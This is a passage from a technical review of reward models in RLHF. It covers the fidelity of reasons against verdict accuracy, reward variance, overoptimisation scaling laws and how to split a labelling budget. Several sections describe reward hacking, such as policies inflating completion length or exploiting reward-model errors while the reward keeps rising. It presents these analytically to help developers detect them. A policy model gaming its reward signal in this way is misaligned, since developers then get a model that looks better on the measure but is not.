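Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write out an assessment of two completions before naming the better one. Researchers can therefore check their reasons as well as their verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user has frozen during a presentation. One completion offers sympathy and practical advice, and the other describes the physiology of anxiety. A reward model correctly prefers the first, but its reason is that the completion has bullet points. Its choice would be scored as fully accurate, yet a policy trained with it might learn to use bullet points instead of sympathy.

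Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that have almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They then trained Qwen3-8B with PPO twice, once with each model as the judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's benchmark scores also rose with Qwen3-14B, but they collapsed with RRM-32B.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each label and checked whether the reward model's reasons matched it. The fidelity score is the share of pairs with both a correct label and matching reasons.

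| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Fidelity, Qwen3-14B | Fidelity, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 44.5 | 30.6 |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| PPE votes | 65.2 | 65.1 | 41.1 | 24.5 |

Across the trained policies, fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with average performance, and accuracy had one of 0.22 to 0.38. These figures appear to cover only seven reward models, and RRM-32B has a large influence on them. For the other six policies, the scores listed in the paper give correlations for accuracy of 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE, and for fidelity of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. Fidelity still correlates more strongly with performance, but the difference is much smaller.

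Fidelity also measures agreement with Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. People checked 53 of its judgements and largely agreed. But a pair can have more than one good reason for its label, and Gemini was told to count vague reasons as failures, as well as wrong ones. Some verdicts marked "spurious" may therefore be sound but badly explained.

Training a generative reward model only to pick the better response can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the model only when both verdict and reason were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut mismatches to 29.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with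 the verdict-only reward model.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a reward model that lists criteria, judges the completions on each, and then names a winner. Training on the winner alone raised its accuracy at picking winners from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Training on both the winner and the criteria raised these accuracies to 76.7% and 65.8%. They also used several reward models to label DPO data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ArmoRM scored higher than their own 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench (90.4 against 87.2), but led to a weaker policy, averaging 42.2 against 48.8. RM-Bench ranked the two reward models in the same order as their policies. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of judging the criteria more accurately, because the paper lists no policy trained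 with the winner-only version.

### Similar in best-of-N, different under PPO

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, studied datasets in which several people had labelled each pair and often disagreed. They trained three standard kinds of reward model with 3 billion parameters. One learnt from the share of votes for each completion, another from the majority verdict alone. The third, a Gaussian model, predicts both an average score $r$ and an uncertainty $s$ for each completion, so that the probability of preferring the first of two completions is

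$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The gold model was UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The three proxies did about equally well in best-of-N. Under PPO, the gold score soon fell with the majority-vote and Gaussian models, but not with the vote-share model. RewardBench accuracy would have been a misleading guide to the PPO results, since the vote-share model scored lowest on that benchmark (71.7%, against 75.9% for majority-vote and 73.2% for Gaussian). On the PPE votes, the vote-share model had the highest accuracy, at 59.3%, against 57.1% for majority-vote and 57.7% for Gaussian.

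Fang and colleagues attribute the falls to reward hacking, but the scale of the scores may also have contributed. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither pairwise accuracy nor the best-of-N winner, but in PPO it has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by ten. The majority-vote model did give larger score differences than the vote-share model. In the Gaussian model, preference labels can't determine the scale, because multiplying $r$ and $s$ by the same number leaves the formula unchanged. Rescaling all the proxies to the same spread of scores before PPO would show how much of the divergence is due to scale.

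Fang and colleagues fixed the scale by adding rough labels that record whether each completion exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. Reward models trained this way picked better completions in best-of-N and remained reliable throughout PPO. Using their uncertainty estimates to penalise uncertain completions also improved the best-of-N picks. But the labels came from another reward model or a language model, so some of the gain may come from that extra model. These policy results all come from reward models trained on one dataset and assessed by one gold model.

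### Matching the test to the use

A developer who wants to filter a dataset or label DPO pairs can rely mostly on pairwise accuracy, because the completions are fixed and no policy is being optimized against the reward model. The test pairs should resemble the dataset in subject, quality and source. If the reward model will also pick each chosen completion from a large pool, the developer is using best-of-N and should test best-of-N performance instead.

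RewardBench 2 is a reasonable way to shortlist reward models for best-of-N. The final choice should come from a trial with the developer's own policy and prompts, at the N they intend to use, because a reward model that works with four samples may fail with 64. Where a program can check the answers, using it is the safest way to judge them.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence supports using benchmark scores to rule out weak reward models, but not to choose among the stronger ones. A best-of-N curve that turns downwards is a useful early warning, but Fang and colleagues found that a reward model can pass that test and still fail under PPO. The developer needs short training runs with the intended policy and KL penalty, with a separate judge scoring the completions at intervals to catch any fall in quality while the reward is still rising. Malik and colleagues also advise applying the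 training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the developer's own base model, rather than using the finished reward model as it is.

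## Whether a better reward model yields a better policy

Benchmarks can rule out poor reward models, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a better one needs to know how much it would improve the policy. Some teams that trained the same policy separately with several reward models found clear gains from better ones, and others found almost none. Their results differ partly because they trained in different ways, used different prompts and tested different abilities.

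### Swaps in which the better reward model won

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) criticized alignment researchers for using off-the-shelf reward models without checking them. They cleaned the HH-RLHF dataset, tested those reward models on it, and compared the results of using better and worse ones. The better models were better proxies for human preferences.

Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested the effect of reward model size in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained Qwen2.5 reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same GRPO recipe. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. The 72B reward model also produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, once the score was corrected for length and formatting. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the policy trained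 with the 72B reward model scored about 3 points higher than the one trained with the 7B, or roughly one more problem solved. Coding scores differed by less than a point.

With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer completions, and its Arena-Hard score fell considerably after the style correction. With the 72B model, length stayed much more stable. However, the shared recipe had no KL penalty, which suited the large reward model better than the small one. Wang and colleagues later tried to stabilise training with the 7B model:

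| Reward model | Training measures | Best step before collapse | Arena-Hard | Style-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| 72B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, bounded rewards | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| 72B | None of these | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

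The 72B rows use a stronger policy, so only comparisons within each reward model are fair. Sequence-level loss averages over each completion before averaging over the batch, which discourages growth in length. Bounding the rewards stops one extreme score from dominating an update. These measures recovered several points for the 7B reward model but did not help the 72B one. A large reward model is therefore better partly because it works without careful tuning. The last change to the 7B runs raised the raw score but lowered the corrected one, so the extra training it allowed may have improved style more than substance.

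In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the size of the reward model fixed and changed how they trained it. All their reward models are generative and start from Gemma 3 12B. The EnGRICH method first trains a helper model on 12,000 human-written critiques. For each new pair of completions, the helper lists the points a sound critique should cover. The reward model then receives a reward for choosing the right completion and a bonus for covering those points correctly.

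They used four of these reward models to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO for 100 steps, on the same prompts each time. RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF are earlier methods that also learn from human critiques.

| Reward model | Average on seven reward model benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on labels only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
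| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The best reward model produced the best policy on all three tests, and only its policy improved on the starting IFEval score. The reward model led by about 3 points on the reward model benchmarks, and its policy led by 2 to 3 points. The other three reward models are within a point of each other, and so are their policies. This evidence is only suggestive, because each IFEval score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points and the table has one score per policy.

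A reward model can also measure one quality better than another. When Wang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter thinking model with the 72B reward model, its Arena-Hard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its IFEval score fell from 66.3 to 45.5. They think the reward model rewarded qualities that people like even when these conflicted with strict instructions.

### Swaps that made little difference

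Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model added only 0.6 points to their overall average, but it raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58. GSM8K is one of two reasoning tests, and reasoning is one of six categories, so this 5-point gain adds about 0.4 points to the average. This one test could therefore account for most of the overall gain.

Their prompts may have limited the gain, because a reward model that scores maths answers accurately can't help much if the policy rarely answers maths questions during training. When Ivison and colleagues trained on maths prompts that matched the test, GSM8K scores reached as high as 62. Maths prompts are of little use, though, if the reward model can't score the answers accurately. Wang and colleagues removed maths prompts from their RLHF data because including them had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points. Grade-school problems are probably easier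 for a reward model to score than competition problems, which would explain why similar prompts helped one team and hurt the other.

Differences in the training recipes may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw a larger effect of reward model size. In both studies, the smallest reward model had about as many parameters as the policy. But Ivison and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty, which limited how far the policy could exploit a weak reward model.

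*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. The experiments used small models and covered only the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers to questions. The result is good evidence that a reward model's accuracy alone can be a misleading guide to policy quality, but weak evidence that a developer of a large model should prefer a less accurate reward model.

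### Ten reward models crossed with ten policies

Swap experiments usually start from one policy, so they can't show how the benefit of a better reward model changes as the policy improves. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied both in *It Takes Two*, building ten policies and ten reward models from Llama 2 7B and training all 100 pairings with PPO.

The policies had learnt to imitate between zero and 10,000 example answers, and the reward models had trained on between zero (leaving the scoring layer random) and 100,000 labelled pairs. All the data came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Lu and colleagues measured each reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, and GPT-4 graded each policy's answers to 1,000 test questions on a ten-point scale.

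In general, better starting policies and better reward models both led to better trained policies, but beyond a certain quality, improving either one added nothing. This may be partly because training was short: PPO ran for only 200 steps with 32 completions each, or 6,400 completions in total.

The experiment comes close to comparing reward models with completions, but it doesn't test the completions in the preference dataset. Improving the starting policy changed the text that PPO sampled and scored, while the pairs used to train the reward models still came from StackExchange. A better starting policy would also score higher even without PPO. A developer therefore can't use the result to decide whether to buy better completions for a preference dataset.

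The reward model comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label accuracy either, because Lu and colleagues varied the number of labels but not their accuracy. They also trained each reward model from an SFT model, and appear to have started the better-ranked ones from better SFT models.

#### Disagreement on the policy's own completions

Lu and colleagues first checked whether unfamiliar prompts caused the levelling off. They didn't seem to, because the policies answered the PPO prompts about as well as those they had trained on, and the reward models could still distinguish good reference answers from poor ones.

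They then had the best policy and the fifth-best policy answer 1,000 PPO prompts. People with computer science expertise chose the better completion in each pair without knowing which policy wrote which. The best reward model's preferences differed from theirs 35% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and about 40% according to its main text.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the reward model struggles to judge the policy's completions, but it also makes many mistakes on the dataset's own completions. The 7B reward model was 66.1% accurate on held-out StackExchange pairs (if, as seems likely, two column headings in another of the paper's tables are swapped) and agreed with people 60.5% of the time on the policies' completions. Its error rate was therefore already 34% on the dataset and only about 6 points higher on the policies' text. Some of its disagreement with people may also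 be a matter of taste.

When Lu and colleagues enlarged the base model from 7 to 70 billion parameters, agreement with people stayed at about 60%. They enlarged the policy at the same time, so this result may not conflict with Wang and colleagues' gains from larger reward models. The larger reward model may have ranked completions more accurately, while the larger policy's completions became harder to rank.

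Removing the prompts on which the reward model disagreed with people improved the trained policy. To avoid collecting new human judgements, Lu and colleagues devised an automatic score called SEAM. In its most successful form, GPT-4 writes 30 deliberately worse answers to each prompt. If $r^+$ is the good reference answer and $r_i$ a worse one, the score is based on

$$\sum_i P(r_i\mid x)\,\max\{R(x,r_i)-R(x,r^+),\,0\}$$

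where $P$ is the policy's probability of writing the answer and $R$ is the reward model's score. A mistake counts for more when the policy is likely to write the overrated answer. (In practice they use a log-probability adjusted for length.) Dropping the worst 20% of prompts improved performance by 4.5%, while dropping 20% at random made no significant difference.

The flagged prompts were largely the same across pairings. The best policy and reward model shared 64% of their worst prompts with the fifth-ranked pair, compared with 20% expected by chance. Many of these prompts may be hard for any reward model of this kind to judge. Filtering them out probably takes less compute than training a better reward model, but the policy is then not trained on them.

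### How an accurate reward model can slow training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, gives another reason why a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. A reward model can rank every completion correctly but give them all nearly the same score. The small differences in reward then change the policy only slightly at each step, so training is slow.

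The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the completions that the policy writes to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

It is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random completions, and it changes when the policy does.

Take three completions, A, B and C, that a policy writes equally often. Suppose their true quality is 0, 0.8 and 1. A "narrow" reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and a "wide" one scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. The wide one wrongly puts B above C. Policy gradient methods such as PPO change the log-weight $\theta_i$ of each completion in proportion to its probability and its advantage over the average score:

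$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

From this one can calculate how fast the policy's average quality rises at the start, and where it ends up.

| | Narrow scores | Wide scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Variance | 0.00007 | 0.20 |
| Initial rate of improvement in true quality | 0.0011 | 0.062 |
| Quality at the optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
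| Quality after unlimited training with no penalty | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The policy starts at a quality of 0.6 and at first improves 56 times as fast with the less accurate reward model. The more accurate one produces a better policy only if there is no KL penalty and training continues long enough. With the penalty, the policy barely changes under the more accurate model, because the differences between its scores are too small to offset the penalty for a larger change.

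Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-\tfrac13$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and it can't grow quickly because its rates of change are small too. This bound covers language models in general, but two further theorems assume that each completion has its own adjustable weight. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a good completion by far the highest score. The other shows that the best reward model can differ between two policies that start out equally good.

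#### What normalisation changes

The comparison in the table depends on the scale of the scores. GRPO, which Wang and colleagues used, subtracts the group's average score from each completion's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The narrow scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the wide ones become −1.41, 0.82 and 0.59. Average quality then improves at nearly the same initial rate with both reward models (0.136 and 0.138). Normalising each prompt's scores separately therefore removes the disadvantage of low variance when the scores are exact.

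Real scores contain errors, and normalisation magnifies them along with the useful differences. An error of 0.02 is trivial for the wide reward model but twice the gap between neighbouring completions for the narrow one. Razin and colleagues similarly note that multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies noise in the gradient. In their preliminary tests, such scaling didn't change the results.

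Their main experiments also normalised the scores, but used a single scale for the whole dataset. This can leave the variance among completions to the same prompt low. If a reward model scores the completions to one prompt at about 0.1 and those to another at about 0.9, the overall spread is wide even if each prompt's completions have almost identical scores.

#### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of pairs. A sixth reward model ranked completions exactly as ArmoRM does, but its rewards had low variance, and it raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate proxies.

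This result is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because Razin and colleagues made the sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. When all prompts share one reward scale, this nearly removes the reward on half the training set, so slow progress is expected. Normalising rewards separately for each prompt would largely undo the change.

Another result doesn't depend on this manipulation. ArmoRM had a variance of 0.26, lower than any of the five proxies (0.31 to 0.63). Early in training, the policy gained more gold reward when trained on a proxy than when trained directly on ArmoRM. With longer training, the policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner, and their gold scores sometimes fell.

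Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the early rise in gold score. In three variants of the experiment with a smaller policy, the correlation was only 0.41, 0.39 and 0.26. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise better in every case, though its correlation was still only 0.29 in one variant. Variance is therefore useful alongside accuracy, but the evidence doesn't support choosing reward models by variance alone.

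Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train six policies. The table shows the rise in gold score, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
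| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

They emphasise that no single reward model is best for every policy. But the one with the highest RewardBench score ranked first for four of the six policies, and the one with the lowest score ranked last for four. For the last policy in the table, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. RM-Gemma had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but never the largest rise in the gold score. High variance makes the policy change quickly, and accuracy determines how much of that change is an improvement.

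### When more optimisation makes the policy worse

Overoptimisation occurs because selecting for high scores favours both good completions and completions that the reward model overrates. As the policy improves, real gains become harder to find, and the reward model's errors account for more of each increase in score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with a gold reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They found that the gain in gold score follows

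$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient) measures how strongly errors reduce it. Both constants differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

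The next table applies the best-of-N formula to two invented reward models. Both have $\alpha=1$, but $\beta$ is 0.3 for the weaker one and 0.2 for the stronger.

| Samples, N | Gain with weaker reward model | Gain with stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 43 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 1,400 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

The weaker reward model peaks at about 43 samples and the stronger one at about 1,400. With four samples, the difference would be hard to detect, but with 1,400 the stronger one gives twice the gain. An experiment with little optimisation can therefore show almost no effect of reward model quality, even when the effect would be large in longer training. This may explain some of the disagreement between the swap experiments.

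Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that policies optimised against larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores and showed less overoptimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance at any size. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting policy.

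Wang and colleagues' runs with much larger reward models fit this pattern. Unlike the 72B reward model, their 7B one encouraged longer completions and needed extra measures to delay collapse. They trained with human preferences rather than a gold model's, so the result isn't just a product of simulation. But Arena-Hard's judge may share biases with the reward model, which would hide some overoptimisation.

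The source of the labelled completions matters as well as their number. Razin and colleagues trained their five proxies on the same prompts but changed the share that came with pairs written by the starting policy. The rest had completions from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. These are three of the five:

| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback completions |
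|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback completions scores highest on an ordinary accuracy test but is the worst at judging completions from the policy it will train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination tended to cause overoptimisation. Using on-policy pairs for half the prompts recovered most of the accuracy on the policy's own text, with almost no loss of accuracy on UltraFeedback. Choosing which completions to label can therefore also improve the reward model, even when the labels are equally accurate.

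## How to divide a budget between data and training

A developer can spend money on prompts, more or better completions, more or cleaner labels, a larger reward model, or more reinforcement learning. The best purchase depends on price as well as effect, and prices for the same item can differ by a factor of several hundred.

### What each part costs

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, February 2025) gives prices for grade-school maths data. GPT-4o cost $0.0023 per worked solution and $0.0011 per preference label. For human work, the paper cites Kiela and colleagues (2021), who estimated $0.50 to $1.00 per written example, and Harrison Lee and colleagues (2024), who paid $0.67 per preference label. A human preference label therefore cost about 600 times as much as one from GPT-4o.

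Judging longer and more varied completions costs more. Geng and colleagues estimate that Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents for each of its 271,000 prompts. This is higher partly because GPT-4o scored several completions per prompt. One human label per prompt at $0.67 would have cost about $180,000. The weak-pair recipe that Geng and colleagues tested has no labelling cost, and its small models need about 6% of the computation that Tülu 3's developers used to generate completions.

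Training can cost much less than the data or much more. Raghavendra and colleagues rented a GPU for $1.75 an hour and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, using LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights. Ten thousand preference labels would have cost $11 from GPT-4o and $6,700 from people. (Their appendix gives a training cost of $0.00001 per example, but their own inputs imply about $0.0002.)

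*Rufus-Air*, by Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), is at the other extreme. It describes Amazon's training recipe for a model with 106 billion parameters. SFT on nine million public examples used 512 H200 GPUs for about 13 days, or 160,000 GPU-hours. Even at $1.75 per GPU-hour, which is probably too low for an H200, that comes to $280,000. Running code to compute rewards adds further costs. The service that runs the model's commands in isolated virtual machines costs Chang and colleagues around $10,000 a month, as much as all of Tülu 3's labels.

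### Written examples or preference pairs

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested how to split a fixed budget between SFT and preference training, in more than 1,000 runs. They started from base models with no prior SFT, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, they varied the share used for SFT and used the rest for DPO. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths.

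With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, using most of the examples for preference training worked better. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Leaving out SFT worked badly, especially in maths. The base model often answered word problems with just a number. After DPO on 10,000 pairs it tried to reason in steps, but in one example it kept repeating the same line of arithmetic. Shifting up to a tenth of the budget to SFT fixed the format and improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages a style that the base model rarely uses.

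The maths data may exaggerate this benefit. The completions in the maths pairs came from a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions. A Llama policy that had also received 1,000 SFT examples was therefore learning from text much like its own, while the base model was not. The budget also leaves out some costs. The SFT examples for the helpfulness task were the highest-rated completions in an existing dataset, so someone had already paid for the ratings.

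These results are based on equal prices for an SFT example and a preference pair. Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price ratio from 10:1 to 1:5. Preference data was still the better purchase in most cases once the model had received some SFT. SFT data was better only when the budget was small or SFT examples were much cheaper than preference pairs.

This seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating GPT-4 worked as well as training on its feedback. The quality of the SFT examples may explain part of the difference. Reddit users wrote the examples for the summarisation task, and their summaries probably left more room for improvement than GPT-4's completions did.

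### More prompts, more samples or a larger reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues tested several ways to spend more on reinforcement learning. Their main policy was GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

One experiment on reward model data used 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, covering more questions worked better than having more solutions per question. For example, five solutions to each of the 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions both make 55,000 examples, but the reward model trained on the first set chose better solutions in best-of-N. The advantage was larger with 64 samples than with four. However, the comparison doesn't account for cost. A new question needs a reliable answer key, while another solution to an existing question takes only computing time.

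Hou and colleagues then trained the policy with reward models of two sizes and different numbers of samples per prompt. The table shows the average score over five tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. The SFT model scored 50.7.

| Algorithm | Samples per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
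| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added between 0.6 and 1.6 points, and quadrupling the samples added between 0.1 and 1.1. Each difference is small enough to be partly due to chance, but the larger reward model did better in all four comparisons.

Using the larger reward model probably also added less compute than drawing more samples. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training it takes six. In GRPO, the policy generates each token, the reference model and the reward model process it, and the policy then trains on it. With the 9B reward model, this takes 18 + 18 + 18 + 54 = 108 billion operations per token. With the 32B model, it takes 18 + 18 + 64 + 54 = 154 billion, an increase of 43%. Going from four samples to 16 increases the total by 300%. The estimate leaves out the one-off compute needed to train the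 larger reward model.

On AlignBench, a test of open-ended chat, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference labels. But larger reward models gave better results on Arena-Hard in Wang and colleagues' experiments at Nvidia. Whether a larger reward model is worth paying for in open-ended chat may therefore depend on the quality of the labels.

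Adding training prompts and using a larger policy, two other ways to spend the budget, helped less than one might expect. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for policy training, but test scores rose mainly at the start and then levelled off while the reward kept climbing. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one.

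Hou and colleagues recommend starting with four or eight samples per prompt and a larger reward model. They then advise collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. Their figures suggest that, for reasoning tasks, a developer should enlarge the reward model before using more than four samples per prompt.

### When cleaner labels are worth their price

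Suppose a developer can choose between labels with 25% random errors and labels with 10%. The sample-size factor, $1/(1-2e)^2$, is the number of labels with error rate $e$ that carry as much information as one perfect label. The ratio between the two suppliers is

$$\frac{1/(1-0.5)^2}{1/(1-0.2)^2}=\frac{4}{1.5625}=2.56$$

The developer needs 2.56 times as many hurried, noisier labels as careful ones, so careful labels are the better purchase only if each costs less than 2.56 times as much. The table shows what $10,000 buys if a careful label costs $0.67, using two invented prices for a hurried one.

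| Errors | Price per label | Labels | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.67 | 14,925 | 9,552 |
| 25% | $0.30 | 33,333 | 8,333 |
| 25% | $0.20 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

If prompts and completions are free, the careful labels are better value than hurried labels at $0.30 each, but not at $0.20. If each new pair costs a further $0.15, the careful labels are better value even when hurried labels cost $0.20, providing 7,805 equivalent labels compared with 7,143.

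The cost of a pair also determines whether to label it more than once. If three labellers each make 25% random errors independently, the majority label is wrong 15.6% of the time. Matching one perfectly labelled pair then takes 2.1 pairs and 6.3 labels, compared with four pairs and four labels when each pair is labelled once. Repeat labelling therefore saves money only if an unlabelled pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label.

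These calculations assume that errors are random, that new pairs are as useful as the first ones, and that training on more pairs costs little. They also assume that the two completions in each pair are close in quality, because the sample-size factor is most accurate for such pairs.

Under these assumptions, human labels would hardly ever be worth buying. If a human label costs $0.67 and a GPT-4o label costs $0.037, human labels with a 10% error rate would be worth buying only if GPT-4o were wrong more than 41% of the time. If a GPT-4o label costs $0.0011, the threshold rises to 48%, which is close to random guessing.

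The main reason to pay human labellers is therefore that a model judge makes systematic errors, such as favouring long completions. More labels from the same judge can't average these out. A small human-labelled sample can reveal the bias. It can also help correct it, as CleanRM did with a clean sample equal to 5% of its training data. For 50,000 pairs, a 5% sample would cost $1,675 at $0.67 per label. If the human labellers share the bias, their labels will make it look like a real preference.

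### Which pairs people should label

A developer who can afford only a few human labels has to choose which pairs humans will label. Miranda and colleagues (2025) developed hybrid preference routing for this. It predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, then uses those predictions to select a mixture. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that they tested it on reward models and best-of-N, which leaves open whether the gains carry over to policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's own method includes DPO training. It buys human labels for selected comparisons and uses a model's preference probabilities for the rest.

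*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also supports choosing pairs deliberately. It reports that adaptive selection gives better estimates of preferences than random selection when human labels are scarce. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove that their method for dividing a budget between correct answers and preference judgements is optimal as the amount of data grows. Their proof concerns statistical estimates, so it doesn't show that a policy would improve.

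The largest practical example is Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. Human annotators carefully checked a small part of them, using search engines to verify factual claims and running code where necessary. The team then tested a reward model on the human-labelled pairs to find its weak spots. For each pair it ranked wrongly, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If it gave the right answer a probability $p$, they retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, or one pair at 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

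Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The team then used reward models and language models to filter and relabel the rest without further human work, keeping 26 million pairs in all. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version averaged 79.3 on seven reward model benchmarks, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2. The best earlier open reward model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Better data seems to have made up for a roughly fortyfold difference in size, although the newer base models probably helped too. Malik and colleagues' PPO results suggest that policies trained with these reward models may not improve as much.

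### A recipe that buys no new labels

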